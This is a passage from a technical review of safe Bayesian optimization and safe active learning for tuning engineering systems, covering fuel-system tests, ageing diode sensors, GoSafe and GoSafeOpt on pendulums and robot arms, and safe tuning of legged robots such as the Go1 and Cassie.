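The original method assumed that the kernel settings were known in advance. Schillinger and colleagues estimated them during the run and capped the lengthscales of the safety GP. The cap was a quarter of each input's range until the program had 10 measurements, and half the range until it had 20. They justified the quarter-range cap with a rule of thumb. With the common squared-exponential kernel, a function on an interval of length 1 crosses zero upward an average of 1/(2πλ) times, where λ is the lengthscale. They expected about two-thirds of an upward crossing, which gives λ = 0.24.

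The path to each measurement also had to be safe, since an engine cannot jump between speeds and abrupt changes can make the pressure overshoot. The program returned to a central safe point after every measurement. It then chose a new setting only if several points on the straight line to it also passed the safety test. This works if the straight line from the central point to any safe setting stays within the safe region.

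Before using the car, the researchers ran simulations to compare ways of choosing the kernel settings. In three variants, they first took measurements in an area an expert had marked as safe, then kept the resulting kernel settings fixed. Each run had 25 measurements, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Kernel settings | Unsafe measurements | Error of the final model (RMS) |
|---|---|---|
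| From 5 initial measurements | 14.7 | 0.590 |
| From 12 initial measurements | 1.2 | 0.038 |
| From 20 initial measurements | 0.1 | 0.134 |
| Estimated during the run, with caps | 0.8 | 0.039 |

With only five initial measurements, most later measurements were unsafe, although the safety rule was the same. With twenty, the run was very safe, but only five measurements were left for exploring the rest of the region.

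On the car, two runs of 25 measurements produced one unsafe measurement, close to the boundary. The final safety model classified 93% of the safe test points as safe, and none of the unsafe ones. The pressure model had an error of 0.70, compared with 0.62 for measurements spread evenly over the safe region. The method was slightly less accurate, but spreading measurements evenly does not account for the limits and is hard to do unless engineers already know where those limits are.

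*Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments* (Schillinger, 2019) describes a test of an older method on a car's fuel system, which allows a rough comparison with safe active learning. The program worked outwards through 25 evenly spread points and began predicting the safety boundary only after first crossing it. Three of the points it tested were unsafe, and it skipped three others that it correctly predicted were unsafe. Safe active learning averaged 0.5 unsafe points over two runs, but the older method was run only once, so the difference could be chance.

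The car stood still in neutral during these tests. A relief valve limited the pressure if a prediction was wrong, but this emergency device should not open often. A violation therefore meant extra stress on the parts, lost measuring time and possibly an emergency shutdown.

Schillinger also used safe active learning and safe Bayesian optimization to tune the fuel system's controller. Active learning maps how performance varies across the safe gains, while optimization searches for the best ones.

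### Safety along a moving trajectory

The measurements above were taken after the pressure had settled. A model of how the pressure changes over time needs data taken while it is still changing, when each input also affects the next few readings. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2018), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, therefore chose short sequences of inputs, called trajectories, instead of single points. They started with 25 trajectories around a safe point chosen by an expert. In practice, the system interrupts a trajectory if the pressure exceeds the allowed maximum.

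The program has to plan each piece of the trajectory while the engine runs the previous one, which left about a second for planning in Schillinger's implementation. The probability that an entire trajectory is safe has no simple formula, so the program estimates it from random samples. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) uses fewer samples when the answer becomes clear early. On an artificial test function, this allowed up to 6.5 times as many learning steps in the same time.

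The choice of measurements also affects safety. In *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024), Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer compared the usual rule, which measures where uncertainty is highest, with one that aims to reduce future uncertainty over the whole region. On the rail-pressure problem, 97.5% of points were safe with the usual rule and 99.2% with the new one, or about 25 and 8 unsafe points over 1,000 steps. Their statistical tests imply dozens of repeated runs, which suggests that they used a computer model of the fuel system rather than a car.

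### Sensors that age during the test

A reliability test wears out the device on purpose, so the device's behavior changes during the test, whereas a fuel system behaves much the same throughout a short test. In *Autonomous Reliability Qualification of Ga2O3-based diode sensors via Safe Active Learning*, Fébba, Callahan and colleagues (2026) studied a gallium-oxide diode that senses hydrogen and temperature. An automated test station exposed it to temperatures of 350–550 °C and hydrogen concentrations of 0–800 parts per million (ppm).

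A healthy diode conducts far more current in one direction than in the other. The ratio of the two currents was the safety measure, and the GP predicted its logarithm from temperature, hydrogen concentration and elapsed time. Including time lets the safe set shrink as the diode degrades. The paper gives the minimum ratio as 150 in its list of settings but as 50 in a figure caption.

The station waits for the temperature, gas flow and current to settle, so nobody knows beforehand when a measurement will finish. The program therefore computed the pessimistic prediction for a range of finishing times and required at least 95% of these predictions to meet the limit. After a short warm-up, it also stayed within 50 °C and 200 ppm of a condition it had already measured as safe.

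The confidence width was 3.5, which corresponds to a 0.023% risk at a single condition and time if the GP is right. But whenever no condition passed the safety test, the program relaxed the test by multiplying the width by 0.85 and tried again. A single reduction raises the risk to 0.15%, more than six times as much.

In the first 100 trials, which used a fixed limit, the station recorded one unsafe measurement. Fébba and colleagues attribute it to a measurement error, because three of its four current sweeps gave very low ratios while the trials immediately before and after looked normal.

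In the next 100 trials, the program moved towards harsher conditions by lowering the limit towards 1, the point at which the diode conducts equally well in both directions. As intended, 24 trials fell below the original limit, but 9 of them also fell below the lowered limit then in force. Under the published formula, the limit practically reaches 1 after about 45 trials, and the program then ignores safety. The nine violations therefore probably occurred in the first 45 or so trials, a rate of about one in five. Some may have been trials that the GP never predicted to be safe, because in this phase the program could choose uncertain conditions near earlier safe ones when its safe set was empty.

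Fébba and colleagues used data from about the first 133 hours to forecast how the diode's current would change over 1,000 hours. They compared the forecast with measurements from a diode from another batch, tested at 400 °C. The forecast reproduced the general course of the ageing but underestimated the later current at 200 ppm of hydrogen. The comparison is not an independent test, because they had also used the 1,000-hour data to design the forecasting formula, with help from AI agents.

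## Pendulums and robot arms with a backup controller

SafeOpt chooses the settings before a trial and receives the scores after it, so it cannot intervene during the trial if the GP was wrong about a setting. On most robots, a computer reads the robot's position many times a second and could switch to a safer controller partway through. GoSafe and its successor GoSafeOpt use such a backup controller to try settings that SafeOpt would rule out. Other recent methods, tested on the same kinds of machine, have no backup and instead change how the program predicts which settings are safe.

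### Safe settings on the far side of a gap

SafeOpt cannot cross a wide band of unsafe settings. Suppose a gain is safe from 0.8 to 1.4 and again from 2.0 to 2.6, and the search starts at 1.0 with the kernel from the earlier worked example (κ = 1, ℓ = 0.5, β = 2). A trial at 1.4 scores 0.05, just above the limit of 0. The correlation between 1.4 and 2.0 is only 0.38, so the pessimistic prediction at 2.0 is −1.83, even if the true score there is excellent. More trials between 0.8 and 1.4 hardly change this prediction, because they provide little information about a gain so far away.

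Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, point out that such gaps can occur even in simple linear systems. They trace SafeOpt's limit to two simplifications, which their own algorithm, GoSafe, drops. SafeOpt predicts safety from the settings alone, ignoring the robot's state, and it assumes that nobody can intervene once a trial has begun.

### GoSafe's three stages

A robot's state is the set of numbers, usually positions and velocities, that describes its motion at one instant. GoSafe's GP predicts safety from the settings and the starting state together. A pair of settings and state counts as safe if, according to the pessimistic prediction, a controller with those settings can start from that state and stay within the limits for the rest of the trial. The search has three stages:

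1. The robot always starts in its usual state, and the program runs ordinary SafeOpt over the settings.
2. The program also varies the starting state. It runs only pairs that the GP predicts to be safe, and it tries to enlarge the safe set rather than to improve performance. The result is a map of states from which some known controller keeps the robot safe.
3. The program tries settings outside the safe set, starting from a known safe state. If the robot reaches the border of the map, a controller that is safe from there takes over.

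If a trial in the third stage ends without a rescue, the program adds its settings to the safe set and returns to the first two stages to explore around them. After a rescue, it puts the settings on a list of interrupted trials. An interrupted trial might have ended well without the rescue, so the program removes it from the list if the map later grows past the state where the rescue happened.

The second stage has to come before the third because, with a small map, the robot would reach the border almost at once and nearly every trial would end in a rescue. The second stage can also reach some separate regions of safe gains without any risky trials. A gain that is unsafe from the usual starting state may be safe from a gentler one, and a chain of these pairs of gains and starting states can lead to a separate region.

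To decide how far the map extends, the program uses bounds on how quickly safety can change. A tested pair (a, x) makes a new pair (a′, x′) safe if

l(a, x) − Lₐ|a − a′| − Lₓ(|x − x′| + ρ) ≥ 0

where l is the pessimistic prediction, Lₐ and Lₓ are the assumed largest slopes with respect to settings and state, and ρ is the rounding error that comes from dividing the states into a grid.

### Conditions for a successful rescue

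GoSafe's theorem extends SafeOpt's guarantee to every moment of every trial. The usual conditions on the seed, the norm and the noise still apply. The rescue adds further conditions, which Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *GoSafeOpt*, spell out for their successor to the method:

- The state must contain everything that affects the robot's later motion. If motor temperature matters and the program does not measure it, a controller that rescued the robot from some state yesterday may fail from the same state today.
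- Between two readings, the robot can move only a known distance, whatever the controller does.
- The safety measure changes with the state no faster than a known slope.
- The limit applies to each moment separately, like a minimum distance to a wall.

A limit on the total energy used per trial would violate the last condition, because the risky controller might use most of the allowance before the backup took over. The backup could then exceed the limit even while working correctly.

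How far the system can move between readings is hard to know in advance. Sukhija and colleagues suggest estimating a conservative value from a simulator or from controlled experiments, for example with the safe seed. But a seed is often a gentle controller, so an engineer would have to add a generous margin to allow for faster motion under untested controllers.

Even if all the conditions hold, GoSafe may miss the best controller, because it can find only controllers whose motion stays inside the map. A safe controller that moves through states outside the map will trigger a rescue every time.

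### The Furuta pendulum

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole hinged to the arm's end. GoSafe tuned two gains, each between 0 and 1, which set how strongly the motor reacts to the angle of the pole and to the angle of the arm. Both angles had to stay within 90 degrees of their central positions, so the pole exceeded its limit only if it fell to horizontal.

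The computer read the state 50 times a second, compared with about 1,000 times on a typical robot. To allow for the delay between readings, the backup controller took over as soon as the pessimistic prediction of the smallest distance to a limit fell below 1. If the program measured this distance in radians, the backup controller took over when the pessimistic prediction was a swing of more than 33 degrees, well before the pole became impossible to recover. After a rescue, the GP received a score of 0 for both performance and safety.

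The first stage took 20 trials and stayed in the region around the seed, and the second took 100 trials. Most trials in the third stage ended in a rescue, but eventually one succeeded in a separate region. SafeOpt then explored that region and found a controller slightly better than the best one in the first region. In several runs of the whole procedure, the pole never dropped.

Baumann and colleagues also ran constrained Bayesian optimization, which found a similarly good controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. GoSafe used 120 trials before it began its global search. Constrained Bayesian optimization is clearly faster when the goal is a small improvement and the device can survive a falling pole. Baumann and colleagues note that the same number of failures would severely damage a more fragile robot.

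The comparison with SafeOpt depends on the kernel. GoSafe's lengthscale for the gains was 0.01, so the range was 100 lengthscales wide. With that kernel, two controllers whose gains differ by 0.02 have a correlation of only 0.14, and 20 trials can map only a small patch of the range. Baumann and colleagues describe the result of those trials as the best that SafeOpt can find, but the patch may have ended where the model ran out of data rather than where the gains became unsafe. The rescues don't show which, because a trial that the backup controller interrupted might not have failed without it. For constrained optimization, the researchers used a lengthscale of 0.1, which partly explains why that method was fast.

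### Backups from ordinary trials

GoSafe's second stage becomes impractical for more complex robots. Describing the position and velocity of a robot's hand takes six state variables, and a grid with 100 values for each has a trillion points, compared with a million for three variables. According to Sukhija and colleagues, using more than three state variables is already difficult.

GoSafeOpt removes the search over starting states. If the state contains everything that affects later motion, a controller that starts from a given state always produces the same motion, however the robot got there. So when a safe trial passes through 100 recorded states, that controller is known to be safe from all 100. GoSafeOpt collects these pairs of states and controllers during ordinary SafeOpt trials.

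During a risky trial, the program compares the current state x with the recorded ones. It lets the trial continue as long as some recorded pair, with controller a and state xₛ, satisfies

l(a) ≥ L(|x − xₛ| + Ξ)

where l(a) is the pessimistic safety margin of that controller, L the assumed slope, and Ξ the farthest that the robot can move between readings. Suppose l(a) = 0.10, L = 2 and Ξ = 0.01. The trial may then continue up to a distance of 0.04 from the recorded state. If the robot is at exactly 0.04 and moves on by 0.01, the next reading is 0.05 away and triggers the backup. The remaining margin is 0.10 − 2 × 0.05 = 0, which is just enough. The program only has to compute distances during the trial, so the check is fast.

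The published experiments used a modified check that required the current state to be close to a recorded one, with different tolerances for states with large and small safety margins. On the robot arm, Sukhija and colleagues defined "close" as a kernel similarity of 0.90 or 0.94, which for their kernel means within about half a lengthscale. They write that suitable tolerances would preserve the guarantee, but they chose theirs using a simulator and some careful preliminary experiments on the arm, not from a known slope.

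Although in theory the program finishes exploring one region before it looks for another, in practice it alternates between local and global trials. On the arm, it runs up to 20 local trials, then up to 5 global ones. In a one-dimensional simulation with two separate safe regions, Sukhija and colleagues found that running five local trials at a time led to the better region sooner than running ten. With only one, the global search failed and the program got stuck at a poor setting, presumably because it had recorded too few states from which it could rescue the system.

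### The Franka arm on hardware

The hardware test used a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. Its hand had to follow a path close to a wall. The arm ran an impedance controller, which pulls the hand towards its target position like a damped spring. The program tuned three stiffness settings, one for each direction. Each could range from 0 to 1.2, with 1 giving the manufacturer's stiffness. The safe seed was 0.6 in every direction, which is softer than the manufacturer's setting. The safety limit required the hand to stay a short distance from the wall, so a small violation would not have caused a collision.

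GoSafeOpt and the particle-swarm version of SafeOpt from the quadrotor tests each ran three times, with 50 trials per run. Neither method broke the limit. In at least one of the global trials, the controller drove the hand towards the wall and the backup controller turned it away. The arm sent its state 250 times a second, and the program checked it 100 times a second.

Having no violations in 150 trials is good evidence that violations were uncommon, but a method with a 1% risk of violation in each trial would still have none 22% of the time. The baseline also had no violations, so the test cannot show a difference in safety. It does show that the backup allowed GoSafeOpt to take larger risks without a violation.

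GoSafeOpt found considerably better settings than the baseline. It recommended a stiffness of 1.2 in both directions along the path, and this controller tracked the path better than the manufacturer's. Since 1.2 was the top of the range, a stiffer controller might have done even better.

Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the safe settings on the real arm formed separate regions. GoSafeOpt may therefore have outperformed SafeOpt because it was faster, not because it crossed a gap between safe regions. With a lengthscale of 0.1, the step from 0.6 to 1.2 spans six lengthscales in each direction. SafeOpt has to cover that distance in small moves, while GoSafeOpt can jump.

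### The Franka arm in simulation

The clear evidence for crossing a gap comes from a simulated Franka arm. In the first task, the hand had to reach a target quickly, and the program tuned two settings that traded accuracy against control effort. In the second, the hand had to follow a path, and the program tuned four settings. Each method had 20 runs of 200 trials.

| Simulated task | Method | Unsafe trials | Performance |
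|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target, 2 settings | GoSafeOpt | 0.1% | Almost equal to the best found by a grid search |
| | SafeOpt | None | Hardly better than the seed |
| Follow a path, 4 settings | GoSafeOpt | None | Much better than SafeOpt |
| | SafeOpt with particle swarms | None | Limited improvement |
| | Constrained optimization | More than 15 per run | Similar to GoSafeOpt |

In the first task, a grid search confirmed that there was a second safe region, separate from the first. A grid search has to run unsafe controllers, so it would not have been possible on the real arm. GoSafeOpt reached the second region, but SafeOpt never did.

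GoSafeOpt's 0.1% corresponds to about four unsafe trials in 4,000. All of them happened during local search, when the program relies only on the GP's prediction that a trial is safe and does not check whether the backup should intervene. The backup did protect the trials that looked most dangerous. Sukhija and colleagues suggest that SafeOpt would probably have had similar failures if it had started in the other region. A larger confidence width could have prevented the failures but would have slowed the search.

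Researchers have since also used GoSafeOpt on a four-legged robot, but the method still tunes only a few settings. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of safe Bayesian optimization, along with usually ignoring what happens within a trial. The paper points to reinforcement learning methods, such as SAILR, that also keep a backup controller. In training, these methods treat each takeover by the backup controller as the end of the trial.

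### A cheaper estimator

GP methods also slow down as data accumulate, because the standard calculation takes eight times as long when the number of trials doubles. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, replaced the GP with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their method, CoLSafe, predicts the score at settings a as

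μ(a) = Σ K(a, aₜ)yₜ / Σ K(a, aₜ)

where yₜ is the score measured at settings aₜ, and the weight K is zero for trials outside a window of width λ. In the simplest version, all trials inside the window count equally. If three of them scored 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the prediction is 0.9.

The safety test again subtracts an error bound from the prediction. The first part of the bound is Lλ, where L is a Lipschitz constant, as in the original SafeOpt. Within the window, the function can differ from its value at a by at most Lλ. The second part covers measurement noise and shrinks as more trials fall inside the window.

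Baumann and colleagues assumed L = 1.75, a kind of bound they consider more intuitive than a norm, and set the window size λ to 0.5. The first part of the error bound is then 0.875, regardless of how many trials the robot runs. A smaller window would lower it, but each prediction would then use fewer trials.

This trade-off appeared in their simulation of a Franka arm with two settings. CoLSafe's safe set grew quickly and had stopped growing by the 60th trial, while SafeOpt's grew more slowly but ended up larger. A larger safe set is more likely to contain the best controller, so Baumann and colleagues recommend SafeOpt when there are few settings and enough computing power.

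In the same simulation, run on an ordinary laptop, CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds to update the safe set and choose the next settings at the last of 410 trials, while SafeOpt took about an hour. Checking every grid point for safety and possible expansion is a more likely cause of SafeOpt's long computing time than the GP's core calculation, since a laptop can invert a 410-row matrix in well under a second. A more efficient implementation might therefore narrow the difference.

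On the real arm, CoLSafe tuned the same three stiffness settings as GoSafeOpt. This time the seed was the manufacturer's controller, with a value of 1 in every direction. After every five trials, the arm made an extra run with the program's current estimate of the best settings. CoLSafe improved tracking faster than SafeOpt and had no failures, although it has no backup controller. The top of the range was only 20% stiffer than the seed, so any dangerous settings nearby were probably not the stiff ones.

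### Noise with extreme readings

Radar readings and network delays can have heavier tails than the standard safety theorem allows, so extreme errors occur more often. The 2025 method of Tokmak and colleagues for such noise draws many errors from an assumed noise distribution before each trial and uses the largest as the error bound for that trial.

The number of draws follows from two levels that the user chooses. Suppose that the bound may fail for a new measurement with a probability of 10%, and that the method must achieve this with 99.9% confidence over the whole run. With one measured quantity, it needs 71 draws before the first trial and 171 before the 200th. The bounds then enter the confidence width:

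β = B + √(ω/η) × √(ε₁² + … + εₜ²)

Here B is the assumed norm, ε₁ to εₜ are the noise bounds so far, η is a constant in the GP, and ω is a number below 1 that the program computes from the kernel. Larger possible errors make the search more cautious. The engineer no longer has to assume that the errors are roughly normal, but must supply a distribution to draw from and still has to assume the norm.

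The test with heavy-tailed noise used an artificial function. The new method stayed safe, while a standard method tried unsafe settings. But the standard method assumed a noise level of 0.00001, and the actual noise at a setting of 0.5 had a scale 10,000 times larger, at 0.1. The test shows that badly underestimating the noise is dangerous, but not how a standard method would have done with a realistic noise level.

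The Franka test in the same paper was only in simulation, with normally distributed noise. The program tuned two settings for reaching a target and had no violations in 200 trials. Tokmak and colleagues do not report the time per step, but they note that drawing the samples is usually fast and that the calculation happens between trials, so it does not have to keep up with the robot's motion.

### Pendulum tests without a backup

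A follow-up from the same group, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), did run on hardware. It also dropped the norm and sampled whole functions instead of errors. The program repeatedly draws a random function from an assumed family and adjusts it to fit the measurements, allowing for noise. At each setting, the lowest value among these functions becomes the pessimistic prediction.

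The standard formula can require many functions. In an example with 1,000 possible settings, it required 21,338. Only 41 of them touched the upper or lower edge of the range at any setting, and the rest had no effect on the bounds. Tokmak and colleagues therefore used a rule that counts the functions that affect the bounds and adjusts the sample size to match. With this rule, they needed 674 functions for the final bounds and 1,877 in total.

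One experiment tuned two controller gains for a Furuta pendulum on a grid of 10,201 combinations. The pole had to stay within 45 degrees of upright, half the angle allowed in the GoSafe test, and the arm within 90 degrees. None of the 20 trials broke a limit, and the pole swung much less with the final controller than with the first.

The guarantee behind this result is weaker than SafeOpt's in one respect, because it applies to each trial separately, not to the whole run. With the chosen levels, the bounds may fail at any given trial with 10% probability. If every trial had carried a 10% risk of a violation, the chance of 20 clean trials in a row would have been only 12%, so the actual risk was probably lower. The guarantee also assumes that the pendulum's true safety function comes from the same family as the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues built that family from kernel functions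 with a lengthscale of 0.01, so they replaced the norm with another assumption about smoothness.

Two related algorithms that estimate the norm from data have also tuned real Furuta pendulums. *PACSBO* reports 15 trials with two gains and no failures, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* reports 30 trials, all safe. Like the 2026 method, both algorithms try only settings they predict to be safe. This makes a backup controller less necessary, but, like SafeOpt, they cannot cross a gap between safe regions.

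## Legged robots

The pendulums and robot arms in the previous section stand on a fixed base, so a small change in a gain usually causes a small change in motion. A walking robot makes and breaks contact with the ground at every step, so a slightly different gain can make a foot catch the floor. Few researchers have tried safe Bayesian optimization on such machines. The review by Stenger and colleagues lists 28 hardware studies of locomotion, but only two used safe exploration to tune a walking robot, one with four legs and the other with two.

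### Ground contact and the smoothness assumption

A GP predicts the safety of an untried setting from measurements at nearby settings, which works only if the safety measure declines gradually towards the limit. Contact can make it drop abruptly. Suppose a robot scores 0.9 on this measure at gains of 1.3 and 1.4, but from 1.45 upwards a foot catches the floor and the robot falls. With the kernel and noise from the first worked example and β = 2, the pessimistic prediction at 1.5 is 0.26, which is above the limit of 0, so the GP classifies the gain as safe.

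The safety theorem does not cover such a case. With the same kernel, a function that drops from +1 to −1 within 0.01 has a norm of at least 58. A true jump has no finite norm, so no confidence width, however large, restores the guarantee. *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots* (2018) describes this kind of "discontinuous cost function landscape" for two-legged walking.

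Falls also leave little time to react. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) notes that a robot falls easily when the area between its supporting feet shrinks to a line. The area shrinks this way at every step of a trot, in which diagonal pairs of legs move together.

The size of the jump in scores between successful and failed trials depends partly on how researchers score a fall. Stenger and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process (GP) needs scores to change smoothly at the border between success and failure, and a fixed penalty for every fall makes them drop abruptly there. Calandra and colleagues, who tuned a small two-legged robot, used the data from before each fall instead. Marco and colleagues built a GP that learns from the scores of successful trials and from the fact that other trials failed, without needing scores for the failures. According to the review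 *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), they used it to tune the stiffness of a robot's joints while learning which settings fail.

Another option is to change what counts as a nearby setting. In *Sample Efficient Optimization for Learning Controllers for Bipedal Locomotion*, Antonova, Rai and Atkeson (2016) compared controllers by basic features of the gaits they produce. A controller that makes the robot walk can then be far from one that makes it fall, even if their settings are almost equal. This let them tune 16 settings in fewer than 100 trials, but only in simulation.

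### Six gains on a four-legged robot

Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, worked with the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motors. A model-based controller plans the walk and computes a target angle, speed and torque for each joint. The model is only approximate, especially for the motors, so a feedback term corrects the torque:

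τ = τ* + k_P(q* − q) + k_D(q̇* − q̇)

Here q and q̇ are the measured angle and speed of a joint, and asterisks mark planned values. Motors in the same position on each leg use the same gains, so there are three values of k_P and three of k_D to tune.

The best gains depend on the gait. The experiments covered a trot and a crawl, in which the robot moves one leg at a time. Widmer and colleagues described each gait by five numbers and gave them to the GP as context, so the search held the gait fixed but could use data from the trot when tuning the gains for the crawl.

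The search used GoSafeOpt, which has a backup controller for risky trials. Widmer and colleagues extended the method to handle different contexts, in this case gaits. For each gait, their version keeps a separate list of states from which a backup can take over. A new gait therefore benefits from the data the Gaussian process already has, but its list of states starts nearly empty.

A trial counted as safe if, at every moment t,

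v₀ − ‖x*(t) − x(t)‖² ≥ 0

where x is the robot's state, x* the planned state, v₀ the limit, and the squared error a weighted sum over the state variables. The score to maximize was a similar error, added up over the whole trial and with a minus sign.

This definition of safety does not refer to falls. The robot's state has 24 variables, probably the angles and speeds of the twelve joints. If so, the limit does not cover the tilt of the body. A fall would usually disturb the joints enough to break the limit, but a robot lying on its side could in principle keep moving its legs as planned. A limit on tracking error alone did not prevent the quadrotor crash. The Go1's limit is stricter because it applies to the worst moment instead of an average, and if the weights include joint speeds, it also counts violent shaking as error.

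### Results on the Go1

Widmer and colleagues first compared methods in simulation, adding disturbances at the joints to imitate the gap between the model and the real robot. Over ten repetitions, none of the safe methods broke the limit. Ordinary Bayesian optimization broke it in 4.7% of trials with the trot and 8% with the crawl, which would be about two and four trials in a search of 50.

For the trot in this simulation, GoSafeOpt found controller gains almost as good as those from ordinary Bayesian optimization, so requiring safety reduced performance very little. It also found good gains faster than SafeOpt did. For the crawl, the version that reused the trot data did best among the safe methods.

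On the real robot, the search started from roughly hand-tuned gains and ran for 50 steps, apparently for each gait. Widmer and colleagues repeated it three times and observed no violations. If each step was one trial, that makes about 300 trials. A method with an independent 1% risk of violation per trial would have only a 5% chance of completing that many without one. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have had about 19 violations if the simulated rates had carried over, but Widmer and colleagues did not run it on the robot.

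The tuned gains greatly reduced the hip joint's tracking error in both gaits. The best gains for the trot did poorly in the crawl, which confirms that the context was useful. Widmer and colleagues also pushed the robot and put socks on its feet to make them slip. It recovered with the tuned gains but tended to fall with the initial ones. Because the initial gains were rough, the improvement does not show that the method beats careful tuning by an expert. The initial gains were safe for undisturbed walking on a normal floor, but the falls show that this safety did not extend to pushes or slippery ground, neither of which was part of the context.

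The GP also yielded reasonably good gains for two gaits that were not in its data: a flying trot, in which all four feet briefly leave the ground, and a pronk, in which all four legs jump together. The safety guarantee does not cover gains found this way, because it requires a known safe controller for every gait.

Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice and that poor settings for the backup can make the global search unsafe or prevent it. The theorem also guarantees near-optimal gains, but only after a number of trials that grows with the square of the number of candidate settings. Ten values for each of six gains give a million candidates, so 50 trials are far too few for this guarantee to apply.

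### A two-legged robot tuned mostly in simulation

Falls are a more serious matter on Cassie, a two-legged robot about the size of a person, which could damage itself or hurt someone nearby. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics*, tuned a controller that draws on a library of 1,331 precomputed gaits. Hybrid zero dynamics is a method for designing stable, repeating gaits from a full model of the robot, including its impacts with the ground. Each gait in the library has a forward speed, a sideways speed and a walking height. The controller interpolates between neighbouring gaits and adds a correction:

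k_P(p* + δ − p) + k_D(ṗ* − ṗ)

Here p contains the measured speeds and height, p* contains the desired ones, and δ is an offset that compensates for lasting errors. Each of the three quantities has two gains, so there are six to tune, and their best values vary with speed and height.

Yang and colleagues did most of the tuning in simulation, where falls do no damage. Starting from random gains, they ran 100 trials of stepping in place at each of four heights. They then ran 25 trials for each of about 300 other combinations of speed and height, for a total of 8,000 trials.

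The safety limit also came from the simulation. Yang and colleagues gave the simulated robot many commands and recorded the speeds and heights at which it walked without falling. They chose corner points by hand to enclose a region of these gaits. On the real robot, the program tried only settings for which the GP predicted, with a chosen probability, that Cassie would settle into a gait inside the region.

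The weakness of this limit is that it describes gaits, while the search changes gains. Cassie could step in place at the same average speed and height with two sets of gains, yet be steady with one and close to falling with the other. The simulation showed that gaits in the region were stable with the gains it had produced, not with every correction the program might try on the robot.

The hardware search consisted of 30 trials of stepping in place, ten at each of three heights between 0.8 and 1 m. Collecting data for each trial took less than a minute. The program tuned corrections to four gains and two offsets, all for forward and sideways motion. With these corrections, Cassie followed its commands more closely and swayed less than with the uncorrected gains from simulation.

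Yang and colleagues write that the controller never produced "extreme unstable gaits", but they don't report how many falls or limit violations occurred, so there may have been milder failures. They also didn't run the hardware search without the limit. The search used only ten trials per height and started from gains that already worked in simulation, so the robot may never have come close to falling.

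The learned gains were compared with hand-tuned gains only in simulation. The robot followed 1,656 of the tested commands with the learned gains and 724 with the hand-tuned ones. The average error in forward speed fell from 0.09 to 0.05 m/s, and the error in height from 4.5 to 1.9 cm. Yang and colleagues had tuned the gains in the same simulator, which probably favoured them.

### Ordinary Bayesian optimization on the same quadruped

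*Online Optimization of Central Pattern Generators for Quadruped Locomotion* (Zhang, Bellegarda and colleagues, 2024) tuned the controller of a Go1 robot without a safe set and accepted the risk of falls. The controller imitates nerve circuits in the spinal cord, with one oscillator for each leg. It has eight tuned settings, such as how high the feet lift and how quickly the legs swing. The score rewarded walking at the desired speed and using little energy.

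The robot walked on a treadmill and changed its settings while walking, so each trial took only 4.5 seconds. The first two settings were random. After that, the program picked the setting with the highest optimistic prediction, μ + βσ. β started at 5 and fell by 30% per trial after the tenth trial. By the 20th trial it was about 0.14, so the search had almost stopped exploring.

The Go1 learned to walk at 0.4 m/s in fewer than 40 trials, which took under three minutes. When the experimenters tilted the treadmill to 10 degrees, it needed about 20 more trials. It also adapted to loads of up to 15 kg, 25% more than its own weight. After such changes, Zhang and colleagues started with a lower exploration parameter, β = 1.5, because too much exploration could make the robot fall. They name the lack of safety guarantees as a limitation but don't report how often the robot fell.

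| | Go1, joint gains | Cassie | Go1, oscillator settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Safe, with backup controller | Safe, with limit from simulation | Ordinary |
| Settings tuned on hardware | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Starting point | Roughly hand-tuned | Tuned in simulation | Random |
| Hardware trials | 50, apparently per gait | 10 per height | Fewer than 40 for the first task |
| Reported failures | No limit violations | No extreme instability; no count | No count |

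The trial numbers are similar, but the controllers and tasks differ too much for the table to show what is lost by searching safely. The simulation by Widmer and colleagues allows a better comparison because both kinds of search tuned the same gains. It suggests that ordinary Bayesian optimization improves performance only a little over safe search and leads to a few unsafe trials. A 12 kg robot may survive those trials, but a fall by a person-sized robot could end the experiment.

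Some of the protection in the treadmill tests came from the controller and the narrow ranges of its settings. For example, the feet could lift only 6 to 10 cm, and force sensors in them delayed the lifting of any leg that was still carrying weight. In simulation, five searches with only this force feedback ended with an average score of 2.15 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Without any feedback, the average was 1.64 and the standard deviation 0.52. Zhang and colleagues suggest that good settings are rarer without force feedback. A controller that stabilizes itself may therefore make even an ordinary search less risky.

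### Safety while the robot walks

The review by Stenger and colleagues, which covers papers up to 2025, lists no test of safe Bayesian optimization on a legged robot after the 2023 Go1 experiment. Other research aims to keep the robot safe from moment to moment instead of choosing safe gains between trials. *SafeMind* (2026) presents a controller that accounts for uncertainty as the robot walks, and tests it on two four-legged robots, the Unitree A1 and the larger ANYmal C. Its baselines include safety filters, which correct dangerous commands before they reach the motors. The hardware tests left out some competing methods, partly because they were too slow for real-time control.

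*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* also uses an A1 and, like GoSafeOpt, relies on a backup controller. It uses a simplified model of the robot's motion, rather than recorded safe states, to predict when the backup must take over, so its safety depends on how well that model matches the robot.

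## Learned motion models in race cars, mobile robots and drones

The methods in this section choose new commands many times a second while the vehicle is moving, whereas most of the earlier methods score a whole trial before choosing the settings for the next one. A planner compares possible commands by predicting where each would take the vehicle. The GP learns the typical error of a simple physical model of the vehicle, and the planner keeps the vehicle farther from obstacles where that error is uncertain.

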